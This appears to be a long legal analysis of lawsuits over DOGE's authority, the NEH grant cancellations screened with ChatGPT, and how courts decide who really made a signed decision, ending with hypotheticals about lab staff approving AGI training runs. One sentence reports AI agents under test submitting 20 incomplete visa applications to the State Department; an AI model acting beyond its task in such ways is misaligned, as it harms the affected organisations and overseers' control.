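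The states gave the judge no reason. A spokesman for Arizona's attorney general told Bloomberg Government that Musk had abandoned the project and that its mission had essentially collapsed. The Maryland Office of the Attorney General (2026) listed the case as closed because DOGE had become "defunct". This was at least premature, since Gleason indicated in a sworn statement that the government filed in the same case that DOGE was still operating. The nonprofits carried on, telling Chutkan that nobody outside government knew DOGE's formal status or where its staff had gone.

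### The March 2026 ruling

The four nonprofits were the Sierra Club, the Union of Concerned Scientists, the Japanese American Citizens League and OCA – Asian Pacific American Advocates. They sued Musk, DOGE and 16 agencies in March 2025. On 23 March 2026, Chutkan let two of their claims continue and dismissed two others.

Chutkan first had to decide whether the nonprofits had been harmed, since they could not rely on the states' losses. The nonprofits filed statements from members. Two Sierra Club members planned to visit national parks where services had got worse, and a member of the Japanese American Citizens League had cancelled school trips because the parks had no staff to give tours. Scientists had lost research grants and feared losing more. A public health student had lost a federal internship. Chutkan accepted these claims of harm at this early stage, but the nonprofits will have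 to prove them later.

Much of the case then fell away, partly because Chutkan lacked jurisdiction and partly because two of the claims were legally inadequate. She held that:

- the Court of Federal Claims must hear direct challenges to past grant terminations, because reinstating a grant amounts to ordering the government to pay under a contract;
- federal employment boards must hear disputes about dismissals, even though the nonprofits cannot bring cases there;
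- the nonprofits' claim under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for challenging agency decisions, was too broad, because it combined many different actions at 16 agencies;
- the separation-of-powers claim could not stand alone, because it really accused the government of breaking spending laws and the laws that created the agencies.

The last holding contrasts with Chuang's ruling a year earlier, which used the separation of powers as a main ground for the injunction. Chutkan was following a 2025 decision of the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court above her. That decision does not bind Chuang, who sits in Maryland.

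The Appointments Clause claim survived. The government argued that the claim became moot when Musk left, but Chutkan noted that a court could still cancel policies he had started if they were causing harm. The claim could also continue against whoever had replaced him. She took his departure as further evidence that the position was not personal to him. Here she accepted the nonprofits' statement that an SGE has to leave after 130 days, which is not how the Office of Government Ethics interprets the law. But her conclusion does not depend on that statement, since Musk did leave and DOGE continued without him.

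The other surviving claim was that DOGE had acted *ultra vires*, meaning without legal authority. The government pointed to section 3161, which allows a temporary organisation to carry out a "study or other project". Chutkan thought that ending grants, dismissing federal workers and closing agencies would stretch the word "project" too far.

The only claim against the agencies failed, so the remaining defendants are DOGE and its leader, not the officials who signed the terminations. This avoids a separate argument about each of thousands of decisions. It may also limit what the nonprofits can win, since an order against DOGE would not directly require an agency to restart a programme.

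### The argument for the government

The government's best argument is that no law established Musk's post, so he had no legal power to cancel a contract, even when he said he had done so. Legally, each cancellation was the decision of the official who had the power to make it, and anyone it harmed can challenge that decision. On this view, a court should consider a person's legal authority and ignore his actual influence.

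The formal test has practical advantages. Presidents have always had powerful advisers, and the government cited examples from Andrew Jackson's presidency to Barack Obama's. White House aides regularly call departments to tell them what the President wants. If a judge had to measure each aide's real influence, opponents of a policy could sue over almost any of these calls, and the President might need Senate approval for his closest staff. The formal test is also much easier to apply, because a court can read a statute or a delegation without questioning people about private conversations.

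The challengers' claim that Musk was an officer is also in some tension with their claim that no law gave him any authority. Under the Supreme Court's test, an officer uses significant authority "pursuant to the laws of the United States". The government called the second claim a concession that he was not an officer.

The weak point is the claim that people can always challenge the official's decision instead. In the nonprofits' case, Chutkan said that challenges to past grant terminations belong in one court and challenges to dismissals belong before boards that the nonprofits cannot use. Trump had also excluded DOGE from the Administrative Procedure Act's definition of an agency. Judges can still review some decisions through these routes, but a challenge to one cancelled grant would not stop DOGE from ordering the next cancellation.

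### The argument for the challengers

The challengers can rely on a much older case, *United States v. Maurice* (1823). Chief Justice John Marshall, sitting in a lower court in Virginia, considered a man whom the War Department had put in charge of money for building forts, though no statute had created his post. Marshall saw that the words "established by Law" could mean that Congress must create every office that the Constitution does not. They could also mean that the clause covers only offices Congress has created, which would leave the executive free to invent others and fill them. He chose the first meaning because the Constitution seemed to treat creating offices as a legislative power.

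The government's argument about Musk depends on a meaning close to the one Marshall rejected. The Constitutional Accountability Center argued in its brief that the President violates the clause twice when he creates a powerful post himself and then fills it without the Senate's consent. Chutkan reached a similar conclusion, writing that under the government's theory a President could appoint a "Prime Minister" to veto laws or an "Ultimate Justice" to overrule the Supreme Court, and the clause would not apply because Congress had never authorised either job.

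Her examples are deliberately extreme, and the government could answer that nobody would have to obey such people. That answer works only if officials feel free to refuse, which the challengers dispute. *Maurice* is also a limited precedent. It does not bind modern courts, and Marshall still held the man to his written promise to account for the money, so the lack of a lawful office did not undo everything connected with the appointment.

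The *ultra vires* claim may suit the facts better than the Appointments Clause claim does. The challengers would not need to show that Musk was an officer, only that he and DOGE were giving binding orders without legal authority. The tension over "pursuant to the laws" would then disappear, since the claim rests on that lack of authority. But courts reserve this kind of review for extreme errors. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said it is available only when an agency goes entirely beyond its powers and breaks a specific prohibition. Chutkan read that as a rule for agencies that exceed the authority they have, and held that it did not protect a body that has none. Her distinction is sensible, but a higher court might not accept it.

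The Supreme Court has not settled whether someone can violate the Appointments Clause without holding a post created by law. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described the question as open and said courts were considering it in the litigation over Musk.

### The position in late 2026

The temporary organisation closed on 4 July 2026, as Trump had planned, but this did not legally end DOGE. The US DOGE Service has no closing date, and under the January 2025 order, closing the temporary organisation does not affect any other authority the order gave. Chutkan had relied on this wording in March when she concluded that the leader's position would probably outlast the temporary organisation.

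The closure could still weaken the nonprofits' case. They want an order that stops DOGE from directing future cuts, so they need to show that it is likely to direct some. That may be difficult now that Musk has left, the temporary organisation has closed and DOGE's remaining staff are hard to trace. Their case would be stronger if they could identify a policy that DOGE began and agencies still follow, because a court could cancel it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Japanese American Citizens League v. Musk* still listed their case as ongoing in August 2026.

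The Maryland case was also still pending when Bloomberg Government's *US Must Face Claims of Musk Power Overreach as Trump Adviser* (2026) appeared in March. Chuang had ruled in February that the workers' lawyers could question Musk under oath, and the government had appealed. USAID no longer exists, so even a complete victory might not give the workers their jobs back, but the case could still produce a ruling on whether Musk had the power to close the agency.

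## Proving who made a decision that an official signed

Judges in the lawsuits over Musk's role have so far ruled mostly on allegations. In May 2026 a federal court in New York decided a related case on a full record of emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. It found that two DOGE staff members had cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants in the name of an agency's acting chairman. Such findings are rare because courts normally accept an official's signature as proof that the official made the decision.

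### Why a signature usually settles the matter

Under the presumption of regularity, courts assume that officials have done their duty properly unless someone produces clear evidence that they have not. Anyone who claims that the official who signed a decision did not actually make it therefore has the burden of proving it, although the government holds most of the evidence.

The main rule on obtaining that evidence comes from a dispute over the fees that livestock agents charged at the Kansas City stockyards. In 1936 the Supreme Court held that the Secretary of Agriculture, who set the maximum fees, had to consider the evidence himself. Staff could sift and summarise it, but "the one who decides must hear". The agents later questioned the Secretary in court about how he had studied the record and how much he had relied on his staff. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Court held that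 the trial judge should not have allowed this. Nobody may question a judge about how he reached a ruling, and the Court thought an official making a similar decision deserved the same respect. The agents therefore could not question the Secretary to check whether he had made up his own mind, as the law required.

The rule is practical because department heads sign so many decisions that they would have little time for anything else if every losing party could question them. Their staff might also give less candid advice.

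*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) set a limit on this protection. Transportation Secretary John Volpe had approved a motorway through a park in Memphis without making formal findings. The Supreme Court told lower courts to avoid questioning officials about their reasoning. If an official had made findings at the time, a challenger would need "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" to question the official. But Volpe had made none, so the trial court could ask him to explain the decision if it had no other way to review it. Volpe eventually had to reconsider the route, and in 1973 he refused to approve it.

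*Deposing the Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2026), a post on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s Notice & Comment blog, argues that the protection makes sense only when agencies follow their usual routines for considering and documenting decisions. If an agency doesn't document a decision, a court may be unable to tell who made it, let alone why.

### How DOGE chose the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for research, archives, museums and teaching in subjects such as history and philosophy. By law its chairperson awards the grants with the advice of a council of private citizens. NEH had rarely cancelled a grant. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only a couple of cancellations, both for recipients who had broken the terms.

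In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, grants linked to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or environmental justice, and to stop funding what he called gender ideology. According to Judge Colleen McMahon's (2026) *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, NEH staff then rated the connection of each grant awarded since January 2021 to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable, but this review did not end any grants.

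On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE's "Small Agencies Team" met NEH's leaders, including Wolfson and the acting chairman, Michael McDonald. Fox and Cavanaugh were both in their twenties and had no experience in government, grant administration or judging humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into lists he called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He admitted these labels reflected his and Cavanaugh's subjective views.

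NEH gave them its own spreadsheet the next day. Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had rated "not applicable". He pasted each grant's short description into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and give a reason in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

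The question was so broad that ChatGPT linked DEI to the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and a project to digitise old recordings of Boston Pops concerts. It also flagged several projects on Jewish women during the Holocaust. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an intermediary step, but neither he nor the government could name a grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

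Fox and Cavanaugh put about 1,477 grants on their lists to cancel and spared only about 40 of the grants awarded under President Biden. According to McMahon, they cancelled 1,057 of the listed grants solely because they thought the projects related to DEI. They also counted it against a grant if the Biden administration had awarded it.

### What the acting chairman did

On 31 March Fox told McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and would prefer him to "remain on our side". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

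McDonald replied the next day, arguing that DOGE should spare any grant whose spreadsheet entry clearly showed it had nothing to do with DEI. But he also wrote, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox both rejected the recommendation.

DOGE's staff drafted the cancellation notices and sent them between 1 and 3 April from email addresses outside NEH. McDonald let them use his name but did not type the signature. He did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT, and when lawyers later showed him some of the reasons it had given, he agreed that several made no sense. He could not explain why some grants had survived when similar ones had not. NEH's chief information officer told one recipient that DOGE had cancelled the award and that NEH's staff had not realised it was happening.

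Little of this was public at first. Before the two sides exchanged evidence in 2025, McMahon thought that the scholars and associations suing the government had not shown they were likely to win their claim about DOGE's authority. The government had given her 27 documents as the complete record of the decision. None of them showed who had chosen the grants or how, so she had little more to go on than McDonald's name at the bottom of the notices. In December 2025 she ruled that the record was incomplete and ordered the government to add to it. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including the evidence on keyword searches and ChatGPT.

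### Why the court found that DOGE had no authority

The grant recipients won on their claim that DOGE had acted *ultra vires*, or without legal authority, so they did not need to prove that Fox or Cavanaugh was an officer under the Appointments Clause. The nonprofits suing over Musk's role are pursuing the same claim. Courts allow it only if no statute rules out judicial review, the challengers have no adequate alternative, and the defendant has plainly exceeded its powers.

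McMahon found no law that gave DOGE power over NEH's grants. Congress had given the funding authority to the chairperson. Section 3161 deals only with staffing, and the President's orders left grant decisions to the agency heads. Nor could an executive order have given DOGE a power that Congress had withheld. Fox and Cavanaugh were formally employees of the General Services Administration, but this made no difference because DOGE officials had recruited them and they worked on a DOGE team.

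She then concluded that DOGE had made the decisions, and called McDonald's signature "a fig leaf". The government argued that Fox and Cavanaugh had only advised McDonald, but an adviser can't overrule the person he advises.

The government also suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination in the choice of grants. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. There was little sign of review at either of the two layers of approval. Fox apparently accepted ChatGPT's reasons wholesale, and McDonald put his name to Fox's list.

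The court also held that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that they violated the First Amendment by penalising viewpoints the administration disliked. These holdings do not depend on who made the decision, so the grant recipients could still win even if a higher court disagreed about McDonald's role.

The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that the government must rescind the cancellation letters but does not have to pay the money immediately. The Authors Guild, a writers' association and one of the plaintiffs, describes the order as a permanent injunction restoring all the affected grants.

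### Possible grounds for an appeal

It is unclear whether the government has appealed. Its best argument about authority would probably be McDonald's testimony that he "was the final decider". McMahon discounted the testimony because emails written at the time contradicted it. A judge may decide a case without a trial only if there is no genuine dispute about the important facts, and whether a witness is telling the truth is normally a question for trial. The emails are strong evidence, but an appeals court might still think a trial should have tested McDonald's account.

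McDonald also shared some of DOGE's aims. He testified that the objective was to start with "a clean slate", so he may have been content to end many of the grants on the list. The court treated the cancellations as a single decision by DOGE, although the evidence that DOGE overruled him is strongest for the grants he tried to save.

The government could also argue that the case was in the wrong court. Two months earlier, in the nonprofits' lawsuit, Judge Tanya Chutkan had held that direct challenges to past grant terminations belong in the Court of Federal Claims. Two Supreme Court emergency orders in 2025 also favoured the government on similar questions. McMahon distinguished those rulings because the grant recipients relied on the Constitution and the limits of DOGE's powers, not on their grant agreements, and did not ask her to order payment. Her reading is plausible, but the justices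 were divided in the second order and have not settled the question.

### The dispute over Musk's deposition

The humanities case depended on what Fox and Cavanaugh had written and on sworn testimony from them, McDonald and Wolfson. The former workers at USAID, the foreign aid agency, have had much more trouble getting comparable evidence about the agency's closure.

On 4 February 2026 Judge Theodore Chuang allowed the workers' lawyers to take depositions (sworn pretrial testimony) from Musk, Peter Marocco and Jeremy Lewin. Marocco had performed the duties of a deputy administrator at USAID. Lewin had led the DOGE team there and had also taken on senior duties at the agency. The government objected under the "apex doctrine", which builds on *Morgan* and protects high-ranking officials from depositions except in extraordinary circumstances.

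Notice & Comment reports that Chuang doubted the three men ranked high enough, since none had headed USAID and all had left the posts in question. Law & Crime quotes him as calling their status as high-ranking officials "at best unclear". He also pointed out that the workers wanted to ask who had given the orders, when, and what position each person held at the time, not why anyone had closed the agency.

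The missing paperwork was central to Chuang's decision. He had previously ordered the government to produce documents showing who had authorised the main steps in the closure and when, but it produced none. He inferred that officials had given important orders orally, so only the people present could say who had made the decisions. The government suggested that the workers first try written questions, agreed statements of fact and interviews with junior staff, but it had not identified any junior employee who was there. *Judge orders Musk deposition over DOGE’s agency takedown* (Bravender, 2026) reported that Chuang concluded there was "no alternative" to the depositions.

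A month later the Fourth Circuit voted two to one to block all three depositions. It issued a writ of mandamus, an exceptional order that corrects a lower court before the case ends. Judges Marvin Quattlebaum and Paul Niemeyer formed the majority and Judge Roger Gregory dissented, according to People For the American Way, a liberal advocacy group that criticised the ruling. The same three judges had put Chuang's injunction on hold in 2025.

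The majority held that the workers had not shown extraordinary circumstances or a real need for the testimony. It also thought that forcing senior officials to testify raised serious separation-of-powers concerns, according to North Carolina Lawyers Weekly's *Mandamus blocks depositions of senior officials in USAID lawsuit* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that the court thought it was too soon to compel Musk to testify, so the workers could ask again after trying other sources.

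Chuang's distinction between who decided and why is sound in principle. *Morgan* protects an official's reasoning, and naming the person who gave an order reveals little about anyone's reasons. But the distinction would be harder to maintain during questioning. If Musk answered that the President had made the decision, the next question would be what the President had told him, and courts have good reason to be cautious about private conversations between a President and his advisers.

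The dispute over adding a citizenship question to the 2020 census also gives some support to the appeals court's preference for other evidence. The Supreme Court stopped lawyers from deposing the Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, but emails and testimony from lower-ranking officials still showed that his stated reason for adding the question was a pretext. The Court refused to accept that reason in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019).

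But Ross's department had left written records, and in the USAID case the government had produced no documents showing who authorised the main steps. Written questions may not reveal this, because government lawyers will draft the answers and nobody can ask an immediate follow-up. The ruling could therefore reward officials for giving orders orally. McDonald's email contributed heavily to the government's defeat in the humanities case, and a telephone call with the same content might never have been discovered.

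### Freedom-of-information requests

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency without first suing over a particular decision. The courts have not settled whether the Act covers DOGE. A unit in the Executive Office of the President counts as an agency only if it exercises substantial authority independently of the President. If it merely advises and assists him, the Act does not cover its records.

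The watchdog group CREW sued for DOGE's records in early 2025. The government replied that DOGE was only an advisory body. A district judge provisionally disagreed and later allowed CREW to gather limited evidence about what DOGE did. The D.C. Circuit let the evidence-gathering go ahead in May because it thought that whether DOGE was only advisory depended on its role in practice.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed the inquiry by holding that whether a body is an agency cannot depend on its ability to persuade. CREW was not entitled to find out what DOGE had recommended to other parts of the executive branch, or whether they had followed its advice. This is fair to genuine advisers, since an economist in the White House does not count as an agency just because departments often agree with her. But it makes it difficult to find out whether departments agreed with DOGE or simply obeyed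 it.

To obtain the records, CREW must show that DOGE made decisions, but the records are the best evidence of who made them. The findings in the humanities case could help, because Fox and Cavanaugh overruled McDonald on the grants he wanted to save, rather than persuading him to cancel them. Those findings concern only one agency, however.

The government has described DOGE differently when that suited it. In the case over DOGE staff's access to personal data at several departments, it argued that DOGE was an agency that could lend staff under the Economy Act, but would not say that DOGE was also an agency under the Freedom of Information Act or the Privacy Act. The judge said that, on the government's account, DOGE was "not an agency when it is burdensome but an agency when it is convenient".

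The government's position has also hurt it in court. To keep DOGE's records closed, the Solicitor General told the Supreme Court that DOGE "has no organic statute" and that its authority was purely advisory. McMahon quoted both points as evidence that DOGE had no power to cancel grants.

If the government wins, the public may have to wait until 2034 to request DOGE's files. The government treats them as presidential records, which people generally cannot request until five years after the President leaves office. Until then, people can ask the agencies where DOGE worked for the messages those agencies hold, but agencies may withhold some internal advice, and their files may have gaps. Fox, for example, sent notices from an account outside NEH. Lawsuits are another source. Tillman (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Deposition Blocked by Appeals Court in DOGE Fight* that several judges had recently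 ordered the administration to disclose information about DOGE's activities.

### When an agency approves a private body's work

Courts have a separate test for agencies that rely on private organisations. The Constitution generally bars Congress and agencies from handing government power to a private body, but a private body may propose a decision if the agency keeps control over it. In a 1940 case about coal prices, the Supreme Court allowed boards of coal producers to propose minimum prices because the boards would "function subordinately" to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change the prices.

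The Court applied the same idea in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for groups such as rural residents, poor households and schools. A private nonprofit company administers the fund and estimates each quarter how much money the fund will need. The FCC uses the estimate to set the rate that telecommunications companies must pay. Under FCC rules, the figures take effect if the agency does nothing for 14 days.

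A campaign group, Consumers' Research, argued that the private company was really setting the charge. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. The majority concluded that the FCC made the decision and the company only advised, because the FCC appoints the company's board and can revise its estimates. The company must also follow the FCC's rules and may not make policy, and anyone who objects to its decisions can ask the FCC to review them.

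This test is mainly about legal power, so an agency can pass it even if it seldom changes what it receives. In 2020, for example, Congress let a private authority write national safety rules for horse racing, and the Federal Trade Commission could reject them only if they were inconsistent with the statute. The Fifth Circuit held this unconstitutional in 2022 because the commission could not question the authority's policy choices. Congress then gave the commission power to change the rules, and another appeals court upheld the amended law.

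Some courts also look at how an agency uses its power. In *Sierra Club v. Lynn* (1974), the Fifth Circuit held that an agency could rely on an environmental study that outsiders had helped prepare only if the agency reviewed it independently and did not "rubber stamp" it.

An approval is therefore most clearly real when the agency has the power to refuse and has used its own judgment. McDonald had the legal power to refuse. The statute put him in charge and the President's orders gave DOGE only an advisory role, so the arrangement would have looked lawful under *Consumers' Research* if DOGE had been a private consultancy. But the emails showed that in practice he could not overrule DOGE.

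The private-delegation test also may not cover an appointee who still works for a company. Once an agency appoints the lab engineer, she acts as a federal employee, so a court would probably apply the Appointments Clause and ethics law instead.

### Evidence that the signer really decided

No court has adopted a standard checklist. The table below draws on the cases above and compares each kind of evidence with the record on the humanities grants.

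| Evidence | What would suggest a real decision | The humanities grants |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | The signer had long enough to consider what was at stake | About three weeks for some 1,477 grants |
| Alternatives seen | The signer saw other options and the case for each | DOGE supplied lists of grants to cancel and to keep |
| Independent advice | People who did not answer to the adviser reviewed the proposal | DOGE added grants that NEH staff had rated "not applicable" |
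| Past refusals | The signer had rejected or changed proposals, and the changes took effect | McDonald asked DOGE to spare some grants, and it refused |
| Knowledge of the method | The signer knew how the adviser had reached the recommendation | McDonald did not know about ChatGPT |
| Reasons | The signer could explain particular choices | McDonald could not say why some grants survived |
| Drafting and sending | The signer or the agency's own staff controlled the final document | DOGE wrote the notices, added the signature and sent them |
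| Freedom to refuse | Nobody without authority had threatened or pressed the signer | Fox claimed to be under pressure "from the top" |
| Messages from the time | They treated the decision as the signer's | McDonald wrote that the decision was DOGE's |

Past refusals are particularly useful evidence because they show that the signer could say no and that others respected the decision. But a low number of refusals proves little by itself. Wolfson testified that NEH's chairs normally accepted more than 90 per cent of their council's recommendations. That did not make them rubber stamps, because outside experts and NEH's staff had already examined each proposal and the chairs still turned some down.

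The time an official had for review is easier to measure, but it also needs context. If McDonald had spent eight hours a day on the grants for all 14 working days between his first meeting with DOGE and 1 April, he would have had less than five minutes per grant. That could be enough to confirm careful work by staff he trusted, but it was far too little to check a list when he did not know how it was made.

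Informal messages usually deserve more weight than a formal memorandum because people writing to colleagues in a hurry have less reason to protect the official account. An agency that expects a lawsuit can write a memo describing hours of careful thought and several rejected options, and the adviser may draft it. When officials keep no written record, as seems to have happened at USAID, a court needs testimony from someone who witnessed the decision.

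## AGI decisions taken by lab staff in government posts

No federal law yet requires a company to get permission before it builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The government reviews new models only when developers volunteer them, and officials with ordinary government posts lead the task force that coordinates AI policy. If Congress did require permission, a lab researcher with a temporary government appointment could lawfully write an approval that a Senate-confirmed official signed without understanding it. Ethics law would most clearly bar her from working on the approval if her own lab had built the model.

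### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. The name is less dramatic than it sounds, because a few days earlier he had ordered agencies to call all AI "super intelligence". His post, which ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reprints, names four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence;
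- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC);
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering;
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management.

They report to Trump and to Susie Wiles, his chief of staff. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a charter, not officially published, that makes Clayton the chair and lists David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as external participants.

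Nobody on these lists is on loan from a lab. Michael used to be Uber's chief business officer, and Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Clayton is a lawyer and former financial regulator. None of the four leaders seems to have built AI models, so they will need technical advice from others.

*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Force has no statutory authority. This matters less than it did for Elon Musk at DOGE, because each leader still has the legal powers of his own post. Clayton has said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The Justice Department has since created its own task force, which National Law Review's *The Implications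 of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes as the department's main point of contact with the Force.

At its first meeting, on 15 October, the Force set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. It discussed no new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The White House set up the group for 120 days, which would end on 12 February 2027 if counted from that meeting. The group must give Trump a report by the end of that period, and the charter raises the possibility of legally requiring labs to report security breaches.

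After AI agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, Clayton told the company to help the affected organisations fix their systems. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) quotes him on the incident but mentions no law requiring Anthropic to comply.

The industry's most direct influence is on the study of AI's risks. The Force commissioned the study from PCAST, the President's technology council. Nearly all of the council's first members were current or former technology chief executives, as Taylor reported. Two of them, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, also signed the White House Accord, the industry's voluntary safety agreement of September 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* reports that the council will consult other experts, including Nobel laureates.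 The council can only advise, but the Force will probably rely on its view of which risks are serious.

### The government's own testers

In the one-page Accord, the companies agreed to adopt internal controls, risk reviews, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Kupor wants the government to be able to check the results itself rather than rely on the companies' reports.

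The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which tests advanced models, is the obvious body to do the checking. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report carried by La Nación. The department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and CAISSI has had only an acting director since. It has also stopped publishing its findings on how safely particular models perform.

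Control of CAISSI is moving towards the White House. The administration planned to transfer three senior CAISSI officials there, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might alter or soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought a closer connection to the President might bring more money and attention. Both could happen, but neither would quickly give CAISSI the experienced evaluators it lacks.

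### Plans for a state AGI project

The best-known prediction of a state AGI project comes from *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected the US government to take charge of AGI by about 2027 or 2028. The labs would formally volunteer to take part, perhaps through a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, and a few hundred of their researchers would move to a secure site. He compared the labs' likely relationship with the Pentagon to that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

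He gave much less attention to the researchers' legal status, which would largely determine what they could decide. As employees of a defence contractor, they could advise on a training run but not approve it. They could also approve it if they had temporary federal appointments and a valid delegation of authority.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project. It proposed multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, so most researchers would presumably have stayed on company payrolls. Los Alamos worked in a similar way during the Second World War, except that its scientists did not own shares whose value depended on the bomb. The University of California employed most of the civilian scientists there under a government contract, and an Army general,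 Leslie Groves, commanded the whole Manhattan Project.

In *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a joint committee of company executives and government officials votes on whether to keep using a model that the lab's own safety researchers distrust. The legal position would depend largely on whom the vote could bind. The officials would be taking part in a corporate decision if the vote bound only the lab. But if it bound the government, the executives would be exercising public power and would need valid appointments, and their shares would be a serious problem under ethics law.

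The administration's own plans are more modest. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan called for a talent exchange that would quickly lend AI specialists between federal agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Fed Chief AI Officers Council Emerges as Key Action Plan Coordinator*. The exchange is for existing federal staff, but that could include people who joined an agency from a company. For example, a lab manager on leave who entered government through Tech Force could presumably move to CAISSI.

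### Approving a training run

A training run is the process, often lasting months, in which computers build a new model from data. In a hypothetical case, Congress requires the Commerce Secretary to approve every run above a certain size. A lab researcher joins the department on a 120-day expert appointment as a special government employee (SGE). Her lab still pays her salary, and she has $3 million in unvested shares and $1 million in other assets.

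Suppose a lab employee serving in a government department is the only person there who understands the AGI safety tests. She runs them, writes a 400-page report and drafts a short approval. The Senate-confirmed Secretary receives both documents on Monday and signs the approval on Tuesday. Even ten hours of uninterrupted reading would give him only 90 seconds per page, so he probably relies on her judgment.

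The new model does not exist yet, so she can test only smaller or earlier ones. Her recommendation is therefore a forecast of what a much larger model will be able to do and whether the lab could control it. An outsider would find this forecast harder to check than a test result.

| Test | A rival lab's run | Her own lab's run |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently governmental functions | Passed, because she is an appointee and the Secretary signs | Passed |
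| SGE status | Passed, if 120 days was an honest estimate | Passed |
| Outside salary | Passed, because SGEs are exempt from section 209 | Passed |
| Limits on expert appointments | Passed on paper, because the Secretary makes the final decision | Passed on paper |
| Section 208 | Uncertain | Failed without a waiver |
| Impartiality rule | Normally passed | Failed without the agency's permission |
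| Appointments Clause | Passed, because the Secretary is free to reject her draft | Passed |
| Evidence that the signer decided | Mostly failed | Mostly failed |

It is unclear whether Section 208 applies to her decision on the rival's run, because it applies only if the approval would directly and predictably affect her own lab's finances. Her lawyer could argue that any effect is fairly speculative because it depends on whether the run succeeds and whether customers then switch. But if the run would clearly put the rival ahead, investors might lower their valuation of her lab on the day of the approval.

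She would also gain from refusing or delaying the rival, so an approval would be some evidence that she had put her lab's interests aside. A refusal would deserve more suspicion and be more likely to reach a court, because the rival would have good reason to sue and ask for her emails. Perhaps nobody would have as good a reason to challenge an approval.

If her own lab had applied, she would commit a crime by knowingly drafting the approval without a waiver. This would be true even if the Secretary signed it, because section 208 also covers recommendations. He could hardly justify a waiver for someone with three-quarters of her wealth in the lab.

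The approval would stand after her conviction unless the President or a department head rescinded it. Section 218 of Title 18 lets them rescind a licence or decision after a final conviction for a related conflict of interest. But the conviction could take years, and the lab would have finished the run by then. The licensing law would need to let the Secretary stop a run much sooner, and even that power would be little use once the lab had the model.

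Nearly all the kinds of evidence that helped a court identify who really cancelled the humanities grants suggest that the Secretary's adviser made this decision. He had one day, saw no alternative, had no independent advice and could give no reasons except hers. But a court would probably still uphold his approval, because he could have refused and nobody overruled him. The acting chairman in the humanities case, by contrast, had tried to save some grants and failed. The law is much more lenient when an official defers to an adviser than when he gives way to someone without authority, although someone else makes the choice in both cases.

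A lawful approval of the rival's run could therefore be her decision in practice. If she also made it out of loyalty to her lab, it would be governmental only in form, and the tests on paper cannot detect that loyalty.

### Approving deployment

The decision to release a finished model differs in two ways. Evaluators can examine the model itself, and another team can repeat their tests. A company that runs the model on its own computers can also withdraw it if something goes wrong, but it can't recall a model that users have downloaded.

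The financial effect of a release is also clearer, since it can bring in revenue immediately and take customers from other labs. The researcher would therefore probably have to stay out of decisions on rivals' models too, and staff on leave from other labs might have the same conflict. The Secretary could then lose the only person who understood the tests when her judgment mattered most.

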